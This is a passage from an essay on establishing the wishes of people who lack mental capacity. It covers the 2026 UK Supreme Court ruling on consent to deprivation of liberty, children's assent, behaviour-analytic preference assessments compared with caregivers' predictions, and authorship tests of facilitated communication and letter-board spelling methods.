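An obvious objection is that this is still substitution. De Sabbata reports that the legal scholar Dawson faults the committee for never making clear when reconstructing a person's likely wishes becomes deciding for them. Scholten and Gather, whom he also discusses, think it can be hard to distinguish helping a person express herself from steering her away from what she wants. Ruth's son, who may be a vegetarian himself, could call "no meat" the best interpretation of her will, while a nurse who may be tired of arguing over vegetarian meals could call chicken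 the best interpretation of her preferences. Under a best-interests standard, each would at least have to admit to making the decision. An interpreter's decision is presented as Ruth's own, which makes it harder to challenge.

De Sabbata replies that the older model has the same weakness, since a guardian may also struggle to find out what the person would have wanted. Guardianship also shuts her out of the decision and leaves room for abuse. Another reply is that under best interests, someone who knows exactly what Ruth wants can still refuse it because it is bad for her. An interpreter cannot give that reason and has to offer evidence about Ruth, which other people can dispute. This is an advantage when there is plenty of evidence, but when there is almost none, people applying either standard are guessing.

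The phrase also obscures the conflict between a person's past and present wishes. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes that "will" should mean a person's deep and lasting commitments and "preferences" her current inclinations. On that reading, Ruth's preference for the chicken conflicts with her will, and the committee's formula does not settle which should prevail.

The United Kingdom ratified the convention in 2009, but English judges still apply the best interests standard of the 2005 Act.

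### Consent without capacity

In June 2026 the UK's highest court gave present wishes much more legal weight, but the case concerned a narrower question than who should decide on a person's behalf. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to deprive people of their liberty only under a lawful procedure and with quick access to a court. According to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, this has given people who lack capacity and live under close control two independent assessors, a representative, and a way to challenge the arrangement in the Court of Protection. These safeguards apply only if the person's situation counts as a deprivation of liberty.

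For twelve years the definition of a deprivation of liberty came from a case called Cheshire West (2014), which concerned a man known as P and two young women known as MIG and MEG. A majority of the Supreme Court held that people who lack capacity to decide about their living arrangements are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers called this the acid test. It made no difference whether the person was happy ("a gilded cage is still a cage", in Lady Hale's words), because the majority thought that someone without capacity could not validly consent.

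Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice that contradicted this. Under the draft, people without capacity could consent to their confinement by expressing wishes and feelings that went beyond acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could issue the code without breaching Article 5.

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously answered that he could. They overruled *Cheshire West*, finding six errors in it. The majority in that case had treated the acid test as enough by itself, when judges must weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions together. The majority had also been wrong to treat compliance as always irrelevant, to disregard how normal the setting was, and to disregard the purpose of the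 restrictions. It had overlooked that a person's own condition, rather than other people, may stop her leaving. Finally, it had equated a lack of legal capacity with a lack of valid consent.

Valid consent in this sense requires much less than capacity. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) set out the requirements in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*. The person must be conscious of her surroundings, understand her living circumstances well enough at a basic level to express a view of them, and show that she accepts them. Suppose Ruth's care home locks its front door and staff would stop her if she tried to go out alone. She cannot weigh living there against living with her son, so she lacks capacity to decide. But she knows that she lives there, greets the staff warmly and never asks to leave. She would have been deprived of her liberty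 under the acid test, but she probably isn't under the current law.

Her consent means only that the Article 5 safeguards do not apply. Others still choose where she lives, in her best interests.

The justices recognised that carers can misread people, and held that nobody should infer valid consent where there is "serious doubt" about someone's attitude. Compliance is weaker evidence of consent if the person takes sedatives that could suppress an objection. But the justices accepted that a resident who understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object, but doesn't, may count as tacitly consenting.

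The court concluded that MIG, who was happy in a family-style placement, had validly consented. It reached the same conclusion about MEG, although she lived in a small National Health Service home, took tranquillisers and had outbursts during which staff sometimes restrained her. She had shown no wish to leave, and the court did not think the drugs had prevented her from forming a view. Because the reference was not about any individual's rights, the justices drew these conclusions from the record of the earlier case.

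People who cannot express any view, such as someone left catatonic by a severe stroke, fall outside Article 5 for a different reason. The court reasoned that they have no physical liberty to exercise, so nobody is depriving them of it. Kelly and colleagues also point to a passage that seems to leave open the possibility that the opinion of whoever has authority to decide in such an adult's best interests might substitute for consent.

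### Compliance and the fear of weaker safeguards

The British government gave care staff its first advice within two weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care warns in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) that compliance "does not automatically mean someone is consenting". It suggests that staff ask themselves how they know what the person understands and wants. Trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away can be objections. Assessors may need to visit several times, read the care notes and talk to family. They should watch for sedation, fear, pressure and the wish not to be a burden. Staff should refer the case to the local authority or the court if they are in doubt, or if the person seems content one day and objects the next.

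Officials also tell assessors to consider what the person used to say. If Ruth once told her son that she would rather die than live in a home, that could indicate an objection even though she now seems happy there. The court was concerned with how people experience their situation now, so the guidance raises Dworkin's problem again and does not resolve it.

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which had argued against the change, warned in Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* that potentially hundreds of thousands of people could lose protection, and that the law might now treat passivity as consent even in people who are restrained or sedated. The judgment is more guarded than that, because it includes rules on doubt and sedatives. But the charities' barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that people who communicate without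 speech may be misunderstood, and that residents who depend on their carers may be afraid to say what they want.

The court had already heard the argument that some people's wishes are too hard to determine. It answered that this is no reason to ignore the wishes of everyone who lacks capacity, including those who can express them clearly.

Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, makes a more basic criticism. If a woman lacks capacity to decide about her care, he argues, she can neither give nor withhold valid consent to it, so calling her contentment "consent" uses the word without its meaning. He cites an earlier European case in which three destitute men asked the police to detain them. The court held that they had not lost the protection of Article 5 by giving themselves up.

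This first argument is not decisive. Someone can know that she hates a place without being able to weigh the alternatives, and it seems odd to count her hatred as evidence but not her happiness. Wells is more persuasive about the consequences of finding that somebody is content. Such a finding removes the duty to justify her confinement, so nobody independent has occasion to ask whether she really is content. The people who run the home are the most likely to make that initial judgment.

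If staff wrongly decide that a resident is content, she may lose the only outside check on a bad home. If they wrongly decide that she is not, she goes through an unnecessary and perhaps intrusive assessment. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the formula for weighing the two errors requires staff to be at least 90% sure before they infer consent. The "serious doubt" standard sets no such threshold, so a manager who is only 75% sure may feel no serious doubt.

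Early cases show that conclusions can depend heavily on who assesses the person. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) describes TW, a care-home resident who repeatedly objected to living there. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with TW concluded that TW was not deprived of her liberty. A social worker's evidence differed, and the council withdrew to a broadly neutral position. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) reports another case, in which Judge Hilder noted that a woman known as BW was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. The judge called this "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

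Cases are harder to decide when the person expresses little. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) summarises a judgment in which Judge Burrows found that AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability, was not confined in the legal sense, since he would need close supervision wherever he lived. The judge also cautioned that mere acquiescence may not amount to consent. Most of the rulings so far depend on their own facts and bind nobody else, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026). Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (2026) reports that a lawyer acting for one vulnerable person has told the court that local authorities now try to end proceedings when they shouldn't. This is one side's allegation, and nobody has yet counted such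 cases.

### Children's assent and dissent

Most young children have never had capacity, so there are no earlier wishes to consult. Their parents usually decide for them. In a 1995 statement on consent, the American Academy of Pediatrics called this "parental permission" rather than consent because, strictly speaking, people can consent only for themselves. It also asked doctors to seek the child's assent by explaining the illness at her level, telling her what to expect, checking what she has understood and whether anyone is pressuring her, and then asking whether she is willing to accept the care.

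The Academy held that doctors should not ask for a child's opinion unless they mean to take it seriously, and that they should tell the child if treatment will go ahead anyway. A four-year-old who needs an injection for a dangerous infection will get it even if she screams. But a child's refusal should carry considerable weight if the treatment is not essential or can safely wait.

A person's dissent matters most in research. American federal rules define assent as a child's affirmative agreement and say that "mere failure to object" is not enough. An ethics board decides which children are able to assent. If it requires the assent of eight-year-olds for a study that offers them no benefit, an eight-year-old can refuse to give blood even if her parents have consented. The board can waive assent if the children's ability to give it is too limited, or if the study offers a direct benefit that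 is important to their health and available only through the research. The first exception matters a great deal for nonspeaking children, because a board may mistake a lack of speech for a lack of understanding.

This rule is stricter than the one the Supreme Court adopted for adults in care, whose silence can count as agreement if they were able to object. The difference is partly defensible because a study can go ahead without a particular child, whereas an adult who needs care has to live somewhere.

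English judges have begun to apply the new approach to children's confinement. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI and children* (2026) reports the case of B, a nine-year-old autistic girl in a council's care. Mrs Justice Henke held that the question is whether a child is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her circumstances and can express a view. The weight given to that view depends on her age, maturity and understanding. Everyone agreed that B's arrangements did not deprive her of her liberty, but the judge also had to consider whether the council could have consented for her if the arrangements had done so. She held that the council could not, because the state would then be consenting to its own confinement of a child. Earlier cases allow parents to consent to the confinement of a child under 16 who cannot decide for herself, but not of a 16- or 17-year-old. The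 judge did not have to decide whether the rule for younger children survives the Supreme Court's ruling.

### When a caregiver may override

Suppose Ruth has soiled herself and refuses a wash. In England, her carer must start by assuming that Ruth can make this decision, and must not treat a foolish choice as proof that she can't. The carer must then try whatever is practicable to help her decide, such as waiting half an hour, warming the room or fetching the colleague Ruth likes. If the carer still reasonably believes that Ruth lacks capacity for this decision and that, taking her refusal into account, washing her now is in her best interests, the carer may wash her in the least restrictive way that works. The carer may lawfully hold her hands only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to Ruth, and only in proportion to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

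Confining Ruth requires further legal approval. According to Wells, either the local authority must authorise a deprivation of liberty in a care home or hospital, or the Court of Protection must order it, and Ruth can have the court review an authorisation.

Some earlier decisions limit what caregivers may do. If Ruth refused a particular medical treatment in advance while she had capacity, and the refusal is valid and applies to her situation, doctors must follow it even if they think the treatment would be best for her. The refusal lapses if she has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Her vegetarianism does not bind anyone in this way because it is not a refusal of medical treatment, but a letter about it would be evidence of her wishes.

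Under American-style substituted judgment, a surrogate has no authority until the patient has lost capacity. After that, the surrogate may set aside what the patient seems to want now, but only to do what she would have chosen. Some states require strong evidence of what the patient would have chosen before anyone may withdraw life support. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" proof of the patient's wishes. When nobody knows what the patient would have chosen, surrogates generally decide based on her best interests.

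The UN committee does not allow anyone to override a person's decisions on the ground that the person lacks mental ability. Support must be voluntary, and supporters may rely on their best interpretation of what the person wants only after making serious efforts to find out. A carer could still pull Ruth out of the path of a car, as anyone would do for a stranger. De Sabbata quotes the psychiatrist Appelbaum's objection that, under this rule, nobody could make people with dementia accept help with their money, health or housing, even if they could no longer look after themselves.

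English law protects an adult's dissent most strongly in research. If Ruth took part in a study under the 2005 Act and pulled her arm away from the needle, the researchers would have to stop, unless they were protecting her from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. This would apply even if she gave no reason and they had not established whether she understood the question.

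## Experiments that let people choose, compared with caregivers' opinions

Ruth could end a study by pulling her arm away from the needle, but that would not show the researchers what she would rather do. Behaviour analysts study how consequences change what people do. Since the 1980s, they have used preference assessments to find out what people like, and have compared the results with what parents, teachers and care staff expected.

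### Three ways to offer a choice

In the simplest procedure, the researcher offers one item at a time. *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1985 version with 16 items, including a mirror, coffee grounds, a hug and an ice pack. The researchers recorded whether the person reached for the item, smiled at it, handled it or ate it. They treated an item as highly preferred if the person did any of these on more than 80% of its trials.

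When items are offered one at a time, some people approach nearly all of them. If a girl reaches for both juice and a cracker every time they are offered, the two get the same score, even if she would always choose the juice over the cracker. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers*, therefore offered people two items at once and gave them only the one they approached first. This separated the items more clearly than offering them singly, and it better predicted which ones people would later work for.

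In the 1996 study, the two items were about 70 centimetres apart and the same distance from the child. The child got five seconds with whichever item they approached, and the therapist removed the other. If the child reached for both, the therapist blocked the attempt. If the child did nothing, the therapist let them try each item and offered the pair once more. Presenting all 120 pairs of the 16 items took about an hour. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* used only six items but presented every pair twice, with each item on both the left and the right, for a total of 30 trials.

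Offering several items together is quicker. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, laid six items in a row and asked the person to choose one. After 30 seconds they removed the chosen item, moved the leftmost remaining item to the right-hand end, and asked again until nothing was left. The order of the choices gives the ranking. This takes six rounds, but the ranking can be too rough to use. In *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency*, clinicians used a similar procedure twice with a client they call Farah and could see no clear order in her choices, so they also ran 30 paired trials.

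### From choices to a ranking

Suppose a boy called Tom chooses among a drum, bubbles, a cracker and a book. He sees each of the six possible pairs twice, with the sides swapped the second time. Each row of the table shows how many times he chose one item over each of the others.

| | Drum | Bubbles | Cracker | Book | Times chosen | Share of 6 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 83% |
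| Bubbles | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Cracker | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Book | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 17% |

Tom's ranking is drum, bubbles, cracker, book. In two of the pairs he took each item once. The items had changed places between trials, so he must have reached to the same side both times, perhaps because he didn't care which he got or because his arm tends to move that way. If he had reached left on every trial, every item would have scored 50%, and the researcher would have noticed.

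The four scores average 50% whether Tom loves all four things or merely puts up with them, so the ranking doesn't show that he likes any of them, even the drum. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, addressed this problem by adding a blank card. Two autistic teenagers who could speak chose between photographs of different kinds of attention and then received the kind they had picked. The blank card brought no attention. One boy chose head rubs on 92% of the trials that offered them and eye contact on 22%. Neither boy ever chose the blank card, so both preferred even their lowest-ranked kinds of attention to none.

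### Will the person work for it?

Taking something off a table takes little effort, so researchers often check a person's top choice with a second test. They make the item available only after a certain action, and if the person then does that action more, the item is a reinforcer.

In 1996 Fisher and colleagues gave five children, aged 5 to 17, a choice of two chairs, or of two squares taped to the floor if they resisted sitting. At first the children spent less than 10% of the time in them. The researchers then put a different item beside each chair, and a child could have it only while sitting there. They randomly assigned the items to the chairs in each session. Then they took the items away and later repeated the comparison.

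A person can still value an item that ranks low in a comparison like this. Newman and colleagues found that the boys would also work for a low-ranked kind of attention when the preferred kind was not available. A care home that removed everything at the bottom of a resident's list might therefore take away things she enjoys.

### What caregivers predicted

In *Identifying Reinforcers for Persons with Profound Handicaps*, Green, Reid and colleagues (1988) offered items one at a time to seven people with profound disabilities, and found that the items they approached did not match their caregivers' opinions of what they liked. Because the caregivers might have known something that a few trials had missed, the researchers then used the items as rewards when teaching skills to five people. Items that people had consistently approached usually worked, but items the caregivers had favoured did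 not unless the person had also approached them in the first test.

The group followed this with four experiments involving 18 people, reported in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Reinforcer Identification Processes* (Green, Reid and colleagues, 1991). Caregivers' opinions again differed from the observed preferences. Highly preferred items were again likely to work as rewards, and other items did not work. The researchers found that their 12 items were varied enough to identify preferences, although caregivers' suggestions sometimes improved the set. They also found that the preferences were likely to last.

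Two years later, *Validating Predicted Activity Preferences of Individuals with Severe Disabilities* (Newton, Ard and Horner, 1993) reported that caregivers' opinions were much more accurate. The researchers asked 24 staff members to rate 144 activities as liked a lot, liked or disliked by each of 14 people with severe disabilities. For each person, the researchers picked two activities at random from each category and offered them in pairs. The ratings correctly predicted 78% of the choices, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

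Much of the difference probably comes from how far apart the items were. Newton and colleagues found that staff were more likely to be right when they had rated the two activities further apart. Suppose a support worker estimates the gap between two activities on a ten-point scale, and her error has a standard deviation of two points. If the true gap is seven points, she will almost always name the preferred activity. If it is one point, she will be right about 69% of the time, even though she knows the person equally well.

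In the Newton study, a third of each person's activities were chosen because staff thought the person disliked them. The lists in Green's studies had no such built-in contrast. According to Fisher and colleagues, half of the people in the 1991 study had at most one highly preferred item on the list, so their caregivers were mostly ranking items the person had not shown a strong liking for. But the lack of contrast can't be the whole explanation, because the items that failed as rewards in 1988 included the caregivers' own favourites, and a caregiver who only confuses items close together in the ranking should still get most of the favourites right.

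Caregivers' familiarity with the items probably matters too. In the 1996 study, five mothers and a grandmother ranked the 16 standard items by how much they thought the child would like them. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with the children's choices, which was not statistically significant. They then ranked 16 items they had suggested themselves, and the correlation was 0.32. A rank correlation of 0.19 corresponds to naming the preferred item in roughly 56% of pairs, and 0.32 to roughly 61%, compared with Newton's 78%. The caregivers did slightly better on the second list even though it should have been harder to rank, since it contained only things they thought the child liked. Perhaps this was because they had often seen the child with a favourite toy but rarely with a standard item such as a hibiscus flower.

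### Caregivers make the list, the person ranks it

Caregivers may be more useful for suggesting items than for ranking them. Fisher and colleagues interviewed each caregiver for 15 to 20 minutes and asked for exact details, which produced items that no standard list would include, such as watching the television show *The Price Is Right* while wearing an Orioles baseball cap. Each child then chose between paired items from the caregiver's list and, on another day, from the standard list. When the test with chairs or squares compared the top item from each list, all five children generally preferred the caregiver's item, although some wavered. One boy hardly chose either item for much of the second comparison before settling on the caregiver's.

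Caregivers had also suggested the top choices of the two teenagers in Newman and colleagues' study. The researchers looked for other options too, by filming each boy with his caregivers and by turning away from him to see what kind of attention he would ask for. This reduces the risk of missing something that caregivers no longer notice.

An interview and a choice test can disagree even when the caregiver knows the person well. In *Evaluating convergent validity between RAISD and MSWO rankings across informants*, Jeglum, Melanson and O'Brien (2023) gave the same kind of interview to caregivers, teachers and the adolescents themselves. The interview rankings rarely agreed with the rankings from observed choices. In an interview, people may forget an activity or name one they approve of but seldom do.

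### Polite choices in dementia care

Studies of people with dementia have also given mixed results. Mesman, Buchanan and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Preferences in Persons with Dementia*, found that family and staff were relatively inaccurate about what patients chose. In February 2026, Bigwood and colleagues reported much closer agreement. Carers named six of the seven favourite activities or types of activity that participants named. When the researchers offered participants the real things, three of the four had at least one of their named favourites among their top choices.

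The study had only four participants, so it shows that carers can know such preferences but gives little evidence of how often they do. All four participants spoke in full sentences and could consent for themselves, so they may have told their carers what they liked. The researchers also took the test items from interviews with the participants and carers, which left little chance of discovering a preference that neither had mentioned.

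The study shows that people's choices can be misleading. Dorothy, who was 96, and her carers had all named drawing as a favourite. In the first sessions she asked the researchers how much they were selling the items for. She also chose a drawing pad and pens, but they were still unused at the next visit. So the researchers began telling her that nothing was for sale and that she would not offend anyone by disliking something. After that she almost never chose drawing, so she may have picked it earlier only to be polite. Her real favourites seem to have included a puzzle, which nobody had named as one.

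Anna, also 96, had ten minutes at a time with seven items on a table. At first she hardly touched them and talked to the researcher instead. The researchers then chatted with her for ten minutes before each session and told her they would be busy with papers. She then spent an average of 58% of each session with a book she had previously ignored. Staff could have concluded from the first result that she had no interest in activities, when she wanted company most.

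The results also depend on which items are offered and how. In *Preference for Leisure Items Over Edible Items in Individuals with Dementia* (Lucock, Sharp and Jones, 2020), six of seven people preferred a leisure item to any of the food, so a test with only snacks would have missed what they liked most. In *Assessing Preference and Stability of Preference for Individuals with Neurocognitive Disorder*, Ford, Bayles and Bruzek (2021) found that people with dementia and similar conditions gave consistent results over time when they saw one item at a time, but not when they chose from several. Several items may have been too many to compare at once, and people's preferences may have been steadier than the rankings suggested.

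Staff also should not assume that someone who cannot answer today will never be able to. In *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion*, Block and Roberts (2025) looked at 357,321 American nursing-home residents whose preferences staff had recorded twice. The person answering changed for 40,799 of them. In about a third of those cases, a relative or staff member answered the first time and the resident answered the second. Nearly half of the residents who took over from a relative had dementia.

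### People who barely move or respond late

All of these procedures require the person to do something an observer can see. Ivancic and Bailey (1996), in *Current limits to reinforcer identification for some persons with profound multiple disabilities*, compared five people who moved often with ten who moved little. All five who moved often showed strong preferences, and four of them worked for their preferred item. Only two of the ten who moved little showed strong preferences, and neither worked for the item.

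When children move too little to reach for things, researchers can count looking and smiling as approaches. Spevack, Wright and colleagues (2008) tried this in *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children* with three children who had profound disabilities and moved very little. They offered each child up to 12 activities, one at a time, and were able to rank the activities for all three children. One of them, a nine-year-old girl, then pressed a switch about four times as often for her top-ranked activity, a musical toy, as for one near the bottom.

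The results for a five-year-old boy were less convincing. He moved in only 3% of the observation periods but looked towards a green flashlight in 82% of its trials, the highest rate for any activity. The lowest was 8%, for having his hands rubbed. Yet when he could turn his head to press a switch, he pressed it about as often for the hand rub as for the flashlight. The researchers had shone the light in his face, so he may have looked at it because it was bright. They also had no comparison period without rewards, so it isn't clear that he was pressing the switch to get either one.

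The children's teacher had known them for three years on average, but her rankings of the activities correlated with the observed rankings at only 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08. These low correlations are less damning because some of the activities were very similar. The list included two unlit candles, one soap-scented and one cherry-scented, and someone could know a child well without knowing which he prefers.

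Ivancic and Bailey also found that the people who moved little took longer to respond. Fisher and colleagues waited five seconds for an approach, whereas Spevack and colleagues waited up to 60. A boy who needs 20 seconds to start reaching would appear to want nothing if given five seconds, but might show a clear preference if given 60. However, the longer the wait, the more likely it is that he moved for some other reason.

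Technology can let people make choices with small movements. *A microswitch-aided program to enable people with extensive multiple disabilities* gave ten people sensitive switches connected to a smartphone, so that each could turn on music or other stimulation with either of two movements. The switches help only if the person can make at least one movement deliberately.

### Things that are not on the table

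Choosing between a drum and a book can't show that a child would love to swim. Adding items helps, but nobody can offer everything. *A Component-Based Leisure Activity Assessment for Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* instead examined what people liked about activities, such as having company. Participants then chose between an activity with the features they preferred and one without them. This approach could help staff make a reasonable guess about whether someone would like an activity they have never tried.

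Wishes about absent or future things are harder to test because the things themselves cannot be put in front of the person. A photograph of a sister can represent her visit next week only if the person understands what it stands for. Before using photographs, Newman and colleagues checked that both boys could match spoken descriptions to pictures with at least 90% accuracy. They also delivered the chosen attention immediately, so the boys could learn what each card led to. In *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, researchers asked people to pick their favourite conversation topic from cards but did not provide the conversation after each choice. This saves time, but someone who misunderstands a card has no chance to find out. Bigwood and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spoken choices identified rewards better when people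 received what they chose.

Choice tests also reveal little about whether a person wants something to stop. A man with a toothache who is offered a puzzle, a magazine and a fan may push them all away because he is in pain, and the researcher will record that he dislikes them.

### From snacks to homes

One objection is that these experiments have little to do with the decisions that matter most. We learn almost nothing about where someone wants to live from their choice of a cracker over a biscuit. The cracker is gone in seconds and they can choose differently tomorrow, whereas a move may last for years and separate them from neighbours they like.

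The objection is right about snacks, but the method can also test larger choices. A woman choosing between two houses could visit both several times, have meals there and stay overnight, with staff varying which house comes first. Once she has learned which house each photograph leads to, they could offer her both photographs and see which she picks. They could also test some features separately, by seeing whether she seeks out the dog or leaves when the television is loud.

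Such visits would still show only how much she likes visiting each house. The staff may make a special effort for a guest, and she may not understand that one house is too far away for her brother to come on Sundays. Someone else would have to judge, from what they know of her life, how much his visits matter to her. Surrogates who predict medical choices for incapacitated patients face a similar problem.

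Some people can say what they want from a home, so the first step should be to ask. Foxx, Faw and colleagues (*Would I be able to*) interviewed six adults with mild intellectual disability who were preparing to leave an institution. The adults were reliable and skilful at stating how they wanted to live, and the researchers then taught them to find out whether a new home would offer what they cared about most. Few disabled people get that much say in where they live. In an American survey of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities by National Core Indicators (2025), 23% had chosen where they lived and 34% had had some input.

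Moving the woman to the wrong house is far more serious than giving her the wrong cracker, so the decision to move her needs more evidence. Reaching for a cracker once is enough reason to give it to her, but one happy lunch at a house is a poor reason to sign a lease. If she refuses to get out of the car at one of the houses on three separate visits, that is good evidence against moving her there, even if nobody can tell what she thinks of the other.

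## Tests of who writes the message in assisted spelling

If the woman choosing between two houses could spell out "I want to live near my brother", staff would find it much easier to learn what she wants. Some nonspeaking people do produce whole sentences like this, but only while someone else supports their arm or holds the letters in front of them. Before signing a lease, staff would need to know whether she or the helper wrote the sentence.

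### Who holds what

In facilitated communication, a helper called a "facilitator" touches the speller, usually supporting their hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while they point to letters (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*). Doug Biklen brought the method to the United States from Australia, and by July 1991 it was widely discussed at a national autism conference. Prizant (2026), in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, recalls sitting on a panel there while enthusiasts said the method worked for everyone they had tried it with.

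In the newer methods, the helper does not touch the speller. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the rapid prompting method while teaching her autistic son, Tito, to write. The helper holds up an alphabet board and uses speech and gestures to prompt the speller to continue. Elizabeth Vosseller, a former speech-language pathologist, trained with Mukhopadhyay and then founded Spelling to Communicate, in which the helper also holds the board and prompts the speller. Spelling to Communicate has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

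Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a session with Ally Betchan, who is 22 and does not speak. When Mukhopadhyay asked her for a story, Ally slowly spelled out "DONNA KNOWS" on a letter board, then seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapped beneath the board or leaned towards a letter, and Ally pointed to the letters for "CARING HURTS". She then quickly jabbed out that Donna loves those who care for her. The story may be Ally's own, but an onlooker could not tell whether the taps and leans encouraged or directed her.

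A helper can give directions without meaning to, because people make small movements that follow their expectations without noticing. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect. *Touch may reduce cognitive load during assisted typing* cites researchers who explain supported typing this way, and others who compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' posture. A helper who expects the word "boat" may relax her grip as the speller's hand nears the B. If she holds the board, she may tilt it, say "keep going" after an O and "look again" after a P, or take the board away once the letters make a word.

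Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller both accept that partners can steer, and Mukhopadhyay says she often sees enthusiastic parents do it. A helper's sincerity is therefore no evidence of who wrote the message. (On a tablet that predicts words, the software is a third possible author.)

### The boat and the key

Suppose a speller called Maya looks at a picture of a boat while her helper, who cannot see it, looks at a picture of a key. Someone then asks Maya what she saw.

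If Maya spells "boat", the word almost certainly came from her, because the helper had no way of knowing it. If she spells "key", it almost certainly came from the helper. Another word such as "tree", a string of random letters or a refusal is harder to interpret. Maya may not know how to spell "boat", or she may be upset. Her helper may also be so anxious about influencing her that the helper stops giving the encouragement Maya relies on.

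Trials in which Maya and her helper both see the boat help show whether poor eyesight or spelling explains her failures. If she nearly always spells "boat" when they have both seen it and almost never when only she has, neither can explain the difference. If she fails both kinds of trial, the test shows very little.

Even if Maya passes, a helper could still write some of what appears under her name. The helper could let her spell "boat" herself, for example, but supply her views on politics. If she fails, she may still understand a great deal and have things to say that she cannot express by this method.

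### The tests of the 1990s

In 1992, lawyers in a sexual abuse case asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out who was making the allegations. Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, had accused her father and brother through a facilitator. Shane showed pictures to Wheaton and the facilitator separately, sometimes the same and sometimes different. Wheaton's typing correctly identified only objects that the facilitator had seen.

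Other researchers ran similar tests. Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitated communication and authorship*, brought the evidence together for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication. They drew on earlier reviews and on experiments that those reviews had not included. They judged authorship only from experimental data, and excluded analyses of the messages' style or content because those assumed that the speller had written them. They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley and colleagues searched for newer experiments four years later and found none. Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists says that nobody should use the technique under any circumstances.

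Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) point out in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* that not every speller failed every test, though they accept that most of the controlled studies went against the method. They attached motion sensors to one speller and his facilitator. *Perspective*, a defence of facilitated communication, reports that the speller's finger began accelerating towards letters before the facilitator's did. This suggests that the speller started the movements himself, but the facilitator could still have led him to the letters. Repeated successes on blind trials would be much better evidence of authorship for the few who might really be writing.

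### A review with nothing in it

Practitioners of the newer methods say the old results do not apply to them because they do not touch the speller. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues looked for tests of these methods for their *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026). According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, they found 5,856 published studies that mentioned rapid prompting or its variants, and none adequately tested authorship by their criteria. An earlier search of 108 studies by Schlosser's group had the same result.

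The 2026 review rests on no experiments, so it provides no evidence either way about who writes the messages. Adding more papers that don't test this would not change that. The 2014 review, by contrast, rested on experiments in which the messages matched what the facilitator knew.

Schlosser and colleagues nevertheless advise people to stop using the methods until someone has tested them. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* explains that a closely related older method has already failed and that attributing words to the wrong person can do serious harm. These are good reasons not to rely on the messages. How strongly that failure counts against the methods depends on how much of the influence in the older method came through touch, which nobody has measured.

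The *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* was due to publish a message-passing study in 2018 that might have begun to fill the gap, but the paper never appeared. The researchers had planned to recruit several participants but ended up writing about one man and his mother, who was his facilitator. She had told people she knew that she was taking part, so they could have identified her, and she withdrew her consent. The abstract is still online and reports that blinded and unblinded tests found no evidence of authentic communication. This is a little evidence against the newer methods, but it comes from one pair, and other researchers cannot examine the full report.

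Defenders say that Schlosser's group designed its review so that it was sure to find no eligible studies. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) points out that the reviewers predicted in their registered plan that they would find few or no studies. They accepted only experiments that controlled what the speller and the helper each knew, and they rejected nearly all the papers after reading only the abstracts. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child uses Spelling to Communicate, compares this to reviewing whether six-month-old babies know that hidden objects still exist, but counting only recent studies in which the babies reach for the objects. That review would find none either, although decades of other experiments show that babies do know this.

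His comparison works only if the excluded methods can distinguish a speller's thoughts from a helper's. Studies of babies' expectations test what the babies themselves know. But researchers who track a speller's eyes or analyse the style of the messages usually don't restrict what the helper knows, so the helper could still be the source of the messages. The criteria were narrow, but they were too narrow only if some of the excluded evidence can show whose thoughts the messages express.

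### Nine spellers in eye-tracking glasses

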